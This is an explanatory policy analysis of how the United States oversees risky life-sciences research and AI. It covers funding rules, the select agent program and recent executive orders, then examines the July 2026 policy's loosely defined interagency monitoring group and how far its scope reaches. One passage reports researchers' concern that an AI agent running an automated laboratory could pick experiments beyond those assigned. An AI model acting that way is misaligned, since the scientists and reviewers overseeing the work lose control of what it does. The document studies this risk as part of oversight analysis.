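# Government interagency monitoring of biology and artificial intelligence

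## Basic terms and how the United States oversees risky biology

Government interagency monitoring of biology and artificial intelligence (AI) means that officials from several agencies jointly track what AI systems make possible in the life sciences, so that a government can notice new dangers early enough to act. In the United States, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates science policy across agencies, committed in July 2026 to convening such a group. The commitment is one sentence in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which is mainly about laboratory work on dangerous microbes.

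### General-purpose models and biological design tools

A general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, is an AI model built for many tasks. It learns mostly from text and images made by people, and biology is one of the subjects it covers. A student could ask one to plan an experiment on how temperature affects the growth of baker's yeast, and get back a list of samples to grow, controls to include and measurements to take. Some general-purpose models now work as agents, carrying out a chain of steps on a computer (searching papers, writing code, processing data) with little supervision.

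A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules or systems. One harmless use is predicting a protein's structure. A protein is a chain of small chemical units that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does in the body. A researcher enters the order of the units, the tool predicts the shape, and a drug developer can then look for a compound that fits it. *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), a Johns Hopkins physician's testimony to a House subcommittee, uses the broader term "biological AI models", which also includes models of whole cells and of how cells respond to change.

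These systems raise different worries because they help different people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), an account of a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, records a broad view that general-purpose models can lower the barriers for people with little training, while design tools may expand what skilled people can attempt. But Pannu points out that agents and AI-written code are making design tools usable by non-specialists. Monitoring chatbots and design tools separately would therefore miss what a person can do with both.

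### In silico research, uplift and dual use

In silico research is done entirely by computer. The name imitates two older terms, in vivo (in a living cell) and in vitro (in a test tube). *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, lists all three together. Designing a protein on a laptop is in silico research, but growing that protein in bacteria is not.

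Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise use, such as a search engine and textbooks. If 40 of 100 students complete a routine laboratory procedure with a chatbot's help, and 30 of 100 similar students complete it without, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model's score on a biology exam does not measure uplift because it does not compare how people perform with and without the model. According to Pannu, the worry in biosecurity is uplift that enables more people to carry out an attack with a biological weapon. This uplift is hard to measure, partly because laboratory work depends on hands-on skill and on data that vary between settings.

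Dual use research is legitimate research whose results people could use for good or harm. Much of biology fits that description, so officials have usually tried to regulate a narrower class. A 2024 federal policy, since replaced, defined "dual use research of concern" as life sciences research whose products or knowledge someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or national security (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, 2024). AI models can be dual use as well. Pannu gives the example of a model that can design a harmless virus to deliver gene therapy. A user could also direct that model to design a virus that escapes the immunity vaccines give. Both uses rely on the same capability, so inspecting the model does not reveal what its user intends.

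### Biosafety and biosecurity

Biosafety covers the practices, equipment and buildings that keep microbes from accidentally infecting laboratory workers or escaping into the surrounding community. A torn glove, for example, is a biosafety problem. Biosecurity concerns deliberate acts such as theft, misuse and intentional release, so a missing vial may be a biosecurity problem. In testimony to a Senate committee, Wolinetz (2024) described biosecurity as protecting pathogens from people who might use them to do harm. Some measures, such as a lock on a freezer room, serve both purposes.

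The meaning of "biosecurity" has changed over time. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) comparison of national rules, cites health department officials who said that people in the 1970s used the word about food, agriculture and environmental health, and that it was not used consistently to mean guarding biological materials until the late 1990s. The July 2026 policy defines it more broadly, to include the protection of "critical relevant biological materials and information". The word "information" is the important one for AI, because a genome sequence or a dangerous design is primarily information.

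### From a computer design to an organism

Biologists who engineer living things design something, build it, test it, learn from the result and design again. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, found in a 2025 assessment that AI-enabled biological tools contribute most to generating ideas and designing. For judging risk, it helps to treat obtaining the genetic material as a separate step between designing and building.

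**Design** means choosing a genetic sequence, in effect a long string of letters, that is expected to give an organism some property. A person, a tool or both together can make the choice. This is difficult because biologists understand only part of how a sequence produces a trait, and a design tool can be no better than the data used to build it.

**Obtaining genetic material.** Someone must turn the genetic sequence into molecules, either by ordering synthetic DNA from a company or by making it on a benchtop machine. The Federation of American Scientists calls this point the "digital-physical boundary". The barrier here is access. When someone orders DNA, the supplier can examine both the sequence and the customer. A national policy the White House released in November 2026 requires recipients of federal life sciences money to buy only from certified suppliers.

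**Building** an organism from DNA means assembling the pieces and getting them working in living cells. This takes equipment and what scientists call tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pick up through lab work and seldom write down. A person can therefore fail at a technique even after a chatbot has described it well.

Only testing can show whether the result behaves as the design predicted. The Congressional Research Service cautioned in 2026 that AI-generated designs may not be viable. Pannu notes that researchers often build a design to find out how well the AI model performs. Testing requires time, laboratory space and safe containment, and if a design fails, researchers have to start over.

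The barriers differ in kind, so removing one does not remove the others. A better design tool does not help a person who cannot get DNA, and DNA is no use to a person without laboratory skill. But all of these barriers can weaken. Skilled researchers have already used AI-generated genomes to make viable viruses that infect bacteria, and automated laboratories, which run experiments under computer control, reduce the expertise and labour that each step needs. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists meeting warned that impressive output from a model may not work in a laboratory, and that today's bottlenecks may not last.

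### Conditions attached to federal funding

For biosafety and biosecurity, the United States government relies on funding conditions, one statutory program for listed microbes and toxins, and voluntary practice rather than a single law.

Funding conditions work like contract terms. An agency writes a policy into its grants, and an institution that accepts the money agrees to follow the policy and can lose its funding if it doesn't. The policy does not have the force of law, but this makes little difference to a university that depends on federal grants.

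The July 2026 policy bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven listed outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. Scientists who apply for life sciences money must state in writing whether their project meets the definition, and their institution must certify the application. If a project might produce one of the outcomes, a single federal body, the independent review body, examines it before an agency decides whether to fund it. An institution that breaks the terms can lose its current funding and its eligibility for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Agencies have 180 days from July 20, 2026 to issue their own guidance. Until that guidance and the review process are in place, the president's May 2025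 suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded work remains in effect.

Under the policy, an institution that receives any federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences research against the definitions, including projects funded by companies or foundations. Every year, it must report any privately funded work that meets the definitions to its main funding agency. The policy encourages the institution to stop such work but does not require it to. The older NIH Guidelines are the National Institutes of Health's rules for experiments with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. GAO notes that an institution must similarly follow them for all such research if it receives NIH money for any of it.

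The largest omission is research at institutions that take no federal money. The July 2026 policy "strongly encouraged" them to adopt equivalent procedures and warned that failure to do so may affect their future eligibility for funding. According to a footnote, stopping this research at every American institution would take further legislation. In 2024 the Congressional Research Service cited an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that roughly a quarter of human pathogen research in the country may take place in the private sector, but nobody knows how much of it would count as high-risk under federal definitions.

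Purely computational research also falls outside the prohibition, even when federally funded, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent that the computer work produced. Pannu observes that the NIH Guidelines assume a scientist deliberately chose each genetic change, and reviewers of such proposals set safety precautions on that basis. But a generative model may draw on anything in its training data, so reviewers have less information for deciding which precautions are needed.

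### The Federal Select Agent Program

The Federal Select Agent Program is based on legislation Congress passed in 2002. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the program, which covers the possession, use and transfer of listed microbes and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The list includes the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox, and the toxin ricin. It had 68 entries in August 2024.

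Anyone who wants to hold a listed agent, regardless of how they are funded, must register, describe the work and the rooms, and pass an inspection. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) also checks the records of each person who will have access. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, 230 organizations were registered at the end of that year, 17 percent of them commercial, and 8,902 people were approved for access. Officials carried out 196 inspections. They can suspend or revoke a registration, refer a case for civil fines, or notify the FBI of a possible crime. In 2024 they did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and they notified the FBI of 14 matters.

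The program's list makes clear what the law covers, but it also limits the program's reach. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service in 2024 say that a list-based approach "assumes that we already know what to worry about". The program does not cover a new organism that matches no entry on the list, however dangerous it may be. It also does not cover a design that exists only as a computer file, because the rules govern possession of the agent or toxin, not knowledge of how to make one. AI-assisted design could produce more of both. The July 2026 policy moved away from lists towards judging research by its likely outcomes, but it left the select agent rules unchanged.

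### Voluntary practice

The rest of this oversight is voluntary. The main American manual on laboratory safety, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, is advisory, but GAO found that institutions often use it as a primary source for their own policies, and some agencies require grant recipients to follow it. An industry consortium of gene synthesis companies also wrote its own common procedure for checking orders and customers.

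Safety practices among AI developers are mostly voluntary. The large companies test their general-purpose models for help with biological weapons and may share the results with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, but no federal law required them to do so when Pannu testified in December 2025. Developers of biological AI models, many of them academic groups, often release new models without even basic safety assessments. Voluntary practice can adapt faster than regulation and cover things that no statute mentions, but it misses anyone who declines to take part, and outsiders may be unable to tell who has declined.

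A start-up could use private money to train a design tool on viral sequences without ever handling a microbe. The funding conditions would not apply because it has no federal grant, and the select agent rules would not apply because it possesses nothing on the select agent list. Under these federal biosafety and biosecurity controls, the company would decide whether anyone examines the tool for danger before its release.

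### What an interagency group is

An interagency group consists of officials from several agencies whom a White House office convenes to share information, compare plans and try to agree on what to do. The members keep their ordinary jobs and normally have only the powers of their own agencies. A CDC official can start the process of suspending a select agent registration, and an NIH official can help to change the terms of a grant. Sitting on the same committee would not allow either of them to order the start-up to hand over its test results.

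OSTP has convened groups of this type before. According to the Congressional Research Service, it chartered an Interagency Biorisk Management Working Group in May 2012 to coordinate ways of strengthening safety and security in research laboratories. A year later OSTP reported that it was using the group to examine whether the country needed national standards for building and running high-containment laboratories. Any binding standards would have had to come from an agency with the authority to write them.

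Such a group can still be useful because responsibility for biology and AI is spread across agencies, and officials at one agency may have only part of the information needed to recognize a pattern. White House backing also carries weight within the government, since under the July 2026 policy the Executive Office of the President, which includes OSTP, has the final say on how each agency carries out the policy. However, this backing gives no new authority over private laboratories or AI companies. The Nextgov news report *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) called the planned monitoring group a "new oversight body", which suggests more power than such a group would ordinarily have.

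## What the monitoring mandate says and leaves unsaid

Before the 2026 sentence announcing the monitoring group, the White House issued three documents on AI, risky biology or both. Each assigned more specific work than that sentence does, and what happened to that work gives some idea of what to expect from the group.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways to oversee the models involved. The Department of Defense had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had 180 days to write a framework for screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and the customers who place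 them. Agencies that fund life sciences research were then to require their grant recipients to buy from suppliers that followed the framework.

The order also required companies to report to the Department of Commerce on their largest models, including the results of safety tests. The threshold for most models was 10^26 computing operations in training, but it was 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold could cover biological design tools much smaller than the leading chatbots.

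Homeland Security and OSTP finished their documents in 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty, and the National Academies published their study that March. A later Trump order makes it voluntary for companies to submit frontier models for safety inspection, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. Synthesis screening has fared better, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes its political momentum partly to a rare agreement between the parties on national security and to companies that want screening rules written into law.

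### Executive Order 14292

On May 5, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. The order suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. According to GAO's summary, it also directed OSTP to strengthen oversight, accountability and enforcement for federal funding of such research.

OSTP had 90 days to revise or replace the synthesis screening framework, 120 days to do the same for the 2024 policy on dual use research and enhanced pathogens, and 180 days to produce a strategy for dangerous research that receives no federal money. The research-training provider CITI Program describes this strategy as a separate track from the funding policy.

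The administration missed all three deadlines. The research policy took 441 days instead of 120. The new screening policy, due on August 3, 2025, came out in November 2026. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* attributes the screening delay to the administration having largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity. The strategy for research without federal money was due on November 1, 2025, but a footnote to the July 2026 policy still says that a working group "will" explore the subject.

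### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended actions for federal agencies. The plan warned, in words that Nextgov quotes, that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". It set three biosecurity tasks, none with a date:

- Require institutions that receive federal research money to use DNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and enforce the requirement.
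- Bring government and industry together, under OSTP's lead, to find a way for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.
- Build and maintain tests of AI models for national security risks, through CAISI, the security agencies and research institutions.

The November 2026 screening policy carries out much of the supplier task, but it applies only to federally funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress would have to act to cover everyone else. The deadlines for changing suppliers had not yet passed when the CITI Program explained the policy to institutions in late November in *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

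The testing task has gone less smoothly. The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

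### Reading the sentence

None of these documents set up a standing interagency group for biology and AI, but the July 2026 policy promises one. According to its section on scope, OSTP "will convene an interagency group to monitor advancements" where the two fields meet. This sentence comes directly after the lines that leave purely computational research outside the funding ban, so it is reasonable to see the group as a substitute for rules on that research.

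Few people have commented on the mandate. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, took it as a sign that computational work was "bang on their radar". But officials did not give the group prominence when they released the policy. There is nothing about AI in the NIH director's statement, Bhattacharya's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), or in the notice that NIH issued to researchers the same day, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

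There is little commentary on the mandate, so its interpretation depends mostly on the wording. To "convene" a group is to call its members together, which OSTP could do with one meeting. The policy uses a stronger verb, "establish", for the independent review body, which must also write a charter, procedures and criteria. The duty to convene falls on OSTP alone. No agency has to send anyone, though agencies have good reason to accept an invitation from the White House.

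The word "monitor" implies more than one meeting, because the field keeps changing, but it implies little else. Officials would be monitoring if they read published papers and company safety reports every few months, or if they commissioned their own tests of new models. The word doesn't give the group a role in approving experiments or in advising the people who approve them.

"Advancements" covers benefits as well as dangers, since a tool that designs better vaccines is an advance. The word is a poor fit for changes that raise risk without scientific progress. For example, an old design tool might become able to run on a home computer, or someone might strip the safeguards from a published model. Both would change who can do what, but a group that took its mandate literally could overlook them.

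The advances must lie at the "intersection of biological sciences and artificial intelligence". The policy defines 15 terms, but not "biological sciences" or "artificial intelligence", so OSTP will have to decide whether the intersection covers a chatbot that gives good laboratory advice or only models built for biology.

The last phrase, "including in silico life sciences research", makes computer-only work one part of the subject, so the group can also follow laboratories in which an AI system chooses the next experiment. The policy defines "life sciences research" broadly and includes bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data.

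The sentence also does not limit monitoring to federally funded work. The group may therefore monitor a privately funded start-up that the policy's funding conditions do not bind.

### What the sentence leaves out

The same policy describes the independent review body in much more detail. Comparing the two descriptions helps separate ordinary omissions from unusual ones.

| | Monitoring group | Independent review body |
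|---|---|---|
| Chair | None named below OSTP | None named |
| Members | Not specified | Officials and experts in 13 listed fields, with no conflicts of interest |
| Deadline for creation | None | October 18, 2026 |
| Budget | None stated | None stated |
| Access to information | None stated | Scientists' written statements, risk-benefit assessments and safety plans, with a right to ask for more |
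| Product | None stated | A recommendation on each proposal, and an annual report |
| Audience | None stated | Funding agencies and the public |
| End date | None | None |

The review body also has no stated budget, chair or end date, so the monitoring group's lack of them is probably normal for a document of this kind. Unusually, though, the monitoring group doesn't have to produce anything or report to anyone. An official who notices a worrying result can tell the other members, but no one outside the group has to receive the finding or respond to it.

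The other serious gap is access to information. Under the policy, funding agencies must send OSTP annual reports on the projects that the review body has examined, along with anything institutions have disclosed about similar work funded by others. OSTP can also audit the written statements that scientists submit. However, all of this material concerns research with biological agents, so it would rarely cover a project that exists only on a computer and would not include AI companies' test results at all. Executive Order 14110 let the government demand such results for the largest models, but the 2026 sentence contains no equivalent.

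A separate provision requires OSTP to review the whole policy at least every four years and consider "new risks arising from emerging scientific and technological advances". The monitoring group's findings would be an obvious source for that review, but it need not happen until July 2030.

### The dated duties

Other people named in the policy have much less time. The periods run from the date of issue, which was July 20, 2026, according to the U.S. Government's web page for the policy.

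- **October 18, 2026 (90 days):** funding agencies and other relevant departments establish the independent review body.
- **November 17, 2026 (120 days):** funding agencies issue guidance to research institutions. The heads of the State, Agriculture and health departments work with the Director of National Intelligence to draw up a list of foreign entities of concern, with which federally funded researchers may not work.
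- **January 16, 2027 (180 days):** agencies complete the guidance specific to their own missions and write the policy's terms into life sciences grants and contracts. Institutions set up review committees of at least five experts, name a contact official and put training in place.

Some accounts give slightly later dates. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the public release on July 28, which would make each deadline eight days later.

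A missed deadline for the guidance holds up researchers, while nobody's work depends on the monitoring group's first meeting. NIH told researchers in July that projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research would stay paused until its new requirements were in place. A scientist with a paused project therefore has a reason to ask why the guidance is late, and a date to cite when asking.

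### Three groups that are easy to confuse with it

The July 2026 policy mentions three other interagency bodies. A news report that one of them had met would not show that the monitoring group had met.

The independent review body judges individual proposals. It should finish each review within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days if an agency asks for an expedited review in an emergency or for national security. Each year it can also randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations, which are scientists' written statements that a project does not meet the policy's definitions. The audits can find risky work that applicants missed or concealed.

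The review body must have expertise in fields ranging from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics and law enforcement. The required fields include cybersecurity but not AI or computational biology, although the body may add others it considers relevant. If a scientist proposes to make a computer-designed agent, the reviewers will have to judge how far to trust the design tool's predictions. The monitoring group could help them, but the two bodies have no formal connection. The reviewers must also decide how to apply the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for this.

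The Executive Office of the President leads a separate coordination group to make the agencies' plans for carrying out the policy consistent, so that a university with grants from three agencies doesn't face three sets of rules. The group's role is administrative, and the policy doesn't assign it to follow scientific developments.

The working group on privately funded research comes from section 5 of Executive Order 14292. That section called for a strategy to govern, limit and track dangerous gain-of-function research that has no federal funding, along with other life sciences research that could seriously harm society. Officials were to draft a legislative proposal where the government lacked the authority to act. The working group therefore has the clearest route to new law of any body in the policy. It would be a natural recipient for evidence about private AI work, but the policy doesn't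 require the monitoring group to send it any.

### Whether the group exists yet

Two searches of news coverage up to December 4, 2026 found no public sign that OSTP had convened the monitoring group. This is weak evidence that the group does not exist, because OSTP could have held meetings without announcing them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires most outside advisory committees to publish a charter and announce their meetings, but it exempts groups made up wholly of federal employees.

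Two of the policy's deadlines had also passed by then. Three news searches and three web searches found no notice that agencies had established the review body or issued the November guidance, and they did not find the list of foreign entities. The searches did not cover the Federal Register or every agency's website page by page, and search indexes can run months behind, so they could have missed a recent notice. Officials need to publish the list only "as appropriate". On the available evidence, people outside the government cannot confirm whether agencies met the first two deadlines.

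Some of the work the group might do is happening elsewhere. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, which summarizes August 2026 reporting by The Washington Post, mentions that OpenAI briefed the White House and about six federal agencies on biological threats. The White House had only a handful of people working on biosecurity at the time.

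The Super Intelligence Force, a new presidential task force on AI led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, discussed biosecurity among other risks at its first meeting in October. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, it commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers and planned a system for AI laboratories to warn the government about breaches and similar problems. Its November 12 meeting dealt with cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

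The task force has a named leader, a commissioned report and the president's attention, all of which the monitoring group lacks. It could take over the group's job, but its agenda is much wider and biology could easily be neglected. Neither news report connects it to the July 2026 policy.

### For and against a loose mandate

A loose mandate can be sensible because it lets OSTP start a group like this quickly, without the negotiations with every agency over who leads and who pays that a detailed charter would require. Members may also speak more freely about early or classified findings if they don't expect to publish them.

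Flexibility is also useful because AI and the offices that deal with it change quickly. If the policy had named CAISI as the group's technical lead, it would have been out of date within four months, because the centre has changed its name and lost its director. Hopkins lists keeping rules adaptable to new technology among the main challenges for synthesis screening, and a group that has to track the technology faces the same difficulty.

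The objection is that no one can hold OSTP to the promise. OSTP would not break any term of the policy if the group first met in 2028, or met once and never again. Deadlines in White House documents have little legal force either, since both executive orders state that they create no rights enforceable in court, but they give outsiders a date against which to judge progress. On October 2, 2026, for example, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the federal screening standard would change in eleven days and that the promised guidance had still not appeared. No one could write a comparable article about the monitoring group, because the policy sets no deadline for it.

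The administration's record under Executive Order 14292 gives some support to both sides. The administration missed three of the order's deadlines, which shows that a date would not have guaranteed a prompt start. But without those deadlines, no one could tell that the work was late, or by how much.

Limited staffing strengthens the objection. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) calls on the president to restore the White House's biodefense capacity before the next crisis. Until that happens, a small staff has to clear every agency's plan for carrying out the July 2026 policy. That work has deadlines, so monitoring, which has no deadline or required product, is the easiest task to put off.

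The arguments for a loose mandate are good reasons to leave open which technologies the group follows and which experts it consults, but much weaker reasons for having no chair, no date for a first meeting and no one to receive the findings. OSTP could settle those three points in a one-page charter without revising the policy.

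## Deciding what falls within the group's scope

OSTP has to decide what the group will monitor, because the mandate doesn't specify. The funding rule just before the monitoring sentence is a good place to start, since it determines which work other federal reviewers are unlikely to see.

### Where the 2026 policy draws the line

The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy treats designing a biological agent differently from making one. Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern" (a listed country, institution or person), even when scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents. But a plan to create or modify an agent falls under the policy if the work meets, or might meet, the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, even if the design came from a computer.

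A university team may spend federal money on using an AI model to design a virus that resists existing drugs. The ban applies if the team also asks for money to make the virus, because drug resistance is one of the seven listed outcomes and such a virus could seriously harm society. Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, interprets the rule this way and advises institutions to include AI-assisted research when they list projects the policy may affect.

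Research that is not prohibited may still be subject to the policy. Federally funded institutions must check bioinformatics research, among other kinds, against the policy's definitions. However, those definitions cover research "with a biological agent", meaning a microbe, infectious material or a component of either that can cause harm. A genetic sequence on a hard drive does not easily fit that description. In practice, a scientist with a computational project would probably sign a statement that it falls outside the definition and face no further review.

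The policy also lists "an information hazard" among the serious harms that research could cause. Its drafters evidently accepted that knowledge alone can be dangerous, but they did not restrict producing dangerous designs on a computer.

The phrase "purely computational" has no definition, and many projects mix computing with experiments. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop talk by a speaker named Brase about Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where most projects combine the two. It reports that the laboratory is extending its existing reviews of risky research to computational work. The July 2026 policy does not call for this. If a team ran experiments on harmless viruses to train a model whose predictions also held for dangerous ones, reviewers applying the policy would assess the experiments but not the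 model.

### What the 2024 policy advised

The previous policy, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), also set no binding rules for computational work. It encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research, "regardless of funding source", if the research could produce models that directly enable the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new agent or toxin. It advised them to weigh benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead, and plan how to share the results and data responsibly.

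A companion document, the U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024), gave the example of tools that predict which genetic changes would make a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or better at evading immunity. After an assessment, the researchers might publish all, part or none of the work. They could also ask their funding agency for help, and the guidance suggested that these conversations would shape later advice.

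At least one institution acted on the federal encouragement to oversee purely computational work. The Van Andel Institute's *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), in force from January 2025, includes procedures for such work and cites that encouragement. Other institutions had little time to follow, because the 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and Trump signed the order to replace it the day before.

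The July 2026 policy dropped the advice. Institutions may keep their own procedures for computational work, but the federal government no longer asks for them. This matters for the monitoring group because a university committee can examine a project before it starts, while federal officials may not hear of it until the model is online. The November 2026 screening policy does not fill this gap. The Congressional Research Service notes that it places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

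### Six test cases

The table shows how the funding rules and the monitoring sentence apply to six kinds of work. "Prohibits" means that the government will not pay for the work, and "review" means that the independent review body examines it.

| Case | Funding rules | Monitoring sentence | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grant to train a genome model, with no laboratory work | Leave it alone, apart from the scientist's written statement | Reaches it | Whether "not prohibited" also rules out review |
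| Federal grant to build an organism that a model designed | Prohibit it, send it to review or leave it alone, depending on the organism | Reaches it | How to judge a design that nobody has tested |
| Company training a protein-design model with its own money | Leave it alone | Reaches it | How the group would learn of unpublished work |
| Chatbot that helps with laboratory problems | Leave the chatbot alone, but apply as usual to its users' experiments | Probably reaches it | Whether general-purpose models belong to the "intersection" |
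| AI agent running an automated laboratory | Apply to its experiments as to any other laboratory work | Reaches it | Who must notice when the agent changes the plan |
| Computational work with an entity of concern | Prohibit it | Reaches it | What counts as involvement |

The genome model is the simplest case, but it shows an inconsistency that the CITI Program found in the policy. One passage requires a review committee only at institutions whose federally funded research might be dangerous gain-of-function work, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life sciences funding. Under the second passage, a computing institute with no laboratory would need a committee of five experts even though it performs no experiments.

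Building a genome designed by an AI model is harder to classify. Research counts as having the potential for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Experts can assess a modified natural virus by looking at its relatives, but they have much less evidence about a genome that resembles nothing in nature, so two panels could reasonably disagree about the same proposal. The ban also covers research that deliberately seeks one of the listed outcomes, even if it will probably fail, provided that success could cause serious harm.

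The company's protein-design model would probably fall outside the policy's definitions even if the company held a federal life sciences grant. The monitoring group could therefore track a model that the funding rules probably would not cover.

Whether chatbots fall within the group's scope depends on how OSTP interprets "intersection". Excluding them would be odd in practice, because a chatbot that explains why an experiment failed helps with laboratory skills, which design tools do not provide.

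A scientist describes the automated laboratory's planned experiments in a proposal, but an AI agent may choose new ones after the grant begins. The Congressional Research Service reports that some researchers have suggested such systems could generate experiments beyond those explicitly assigned to them. The policy requires the scientist to keep evaluating the work, stop if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If nobody checks the agent's choices before the equipment runs them, the scientist may discover the problem only afterwards.

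The last case depends on who does the work and where, not on how dangerous it is. The ban covers research in a country of concern, and research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. A harmless protein study in a listed country would therefore lose federal funding, while work in Ohio on a model that designs new viruses could keep it. The 2024 guidance named seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, but withheld money only for the higher-risk laboratory work that the old policy covered. It is unclear whether "involves" now covers sharing a dataset or co-writing a paper, but applying the word to a foreign scientist who downloads an open American model would be a stretch.

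### The dispute over unrestricted computation

The main defence of the exemption is that a design cannot infect anyone. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired the National Academies' 2025 study of AI in the life sciences, told the workshop that designs are "hypotheses that are on a computer" until someone makes them. She thought the need to filter and test designs limits the danger for now. She also said the tools cannot do complex tasks such as making a highly transmissible virus, because the necessary data do not exist. She thought the benefits currently outweighed the risks, but wanted scientists to watch the tools closely.

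Restrictions also have drawbacks. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the same workshop that gaps in knowledge about H5N1 bird flu exist partly because it has been so hard to study. Stuart added that withholding data from a published model would make it less useful for developing treatments, and that a determined attacker could retrain it on other data. A workshop overview from the National Academies records a broader worry that limits on sharing would slow the development of defences against both natural outbreaks and attacks.

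Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory warned that threats "may not come from nature, but from code". One of her examples was EpiCast, a Los Alamos simulation of how respiratory disease spreads, which helps officials prepare for a pandemic. Such simulations can also trace routes of transmission and show how countermeasures fail. Someone could misuse that information without designing or making a new organism, so the usual defence, the barriers to laboratory work, would offer less protection. Del Valle proposed a framework modelled on nuclear controls that would include monitoring and verification.

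Several workshop participants thought that in silico models could match or exceed the capabilities covered by existing oversight of laboratory research. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that voluntary assessment will not be enough, because academics face pressure to publish quickly, many developers know little about biosecurity, and no standard method exists. At the time, the federal government still recommended voluntary oversight for computational research.

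Published reactions to the July 2026 policy have mostly concerned its breadth. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who thought agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall believed it was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that shutting down research in the policy's broad categories would impede the response to outbreaks. None of these comments addresses the computational exemption, so the case against it rests mainly on arguments made before the policy existed.

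The defenders have the better argument against a ban, but their argument is weaker as a case against monitoring, and Stuart did not use it that way. She was speaking in 2025, and AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria show that some computer-generated genomes work. Someone without federal money could also download a published design and build it without facing the ban or the review. The exemption is reasonable only while making an agent is difficult for nearly everyone, and the monitoring group should keep checking whether it is.

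### Choosing how widely to look

The group could monitor only federally funded research or all research. Agencies already receive proposals for the research they fund, and they can change the terms of a grant if something worries them. Keeping to this research would also let the group avoid handling companies' secrets. But computational projects will produce little paperwork under the July 2026 policy even when the government funds them, so the advantage of a narrow scope is smaller than it looks. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) points out that design tools take less computing power to train than large language models and that developers often release them openly. Many people outside the federal grant system can therefore build one. Leaving these people out would mean missing their work, while including everyone would bring in more papers and model releases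 than a few officials could read. Missing their work would be worse, because the group can handle a long list by ranking it.

The group could monitor only design tools or include general-purpose models too. Design tools alone would be a large assignment. Pannu (2025) lists models of genomes, gene activity, protein structures and more, each with its own specialists. If the group included general-purpose models, its officials might repeat the work of CAISI and the large AI companies, which already test chatbots for biological risks.

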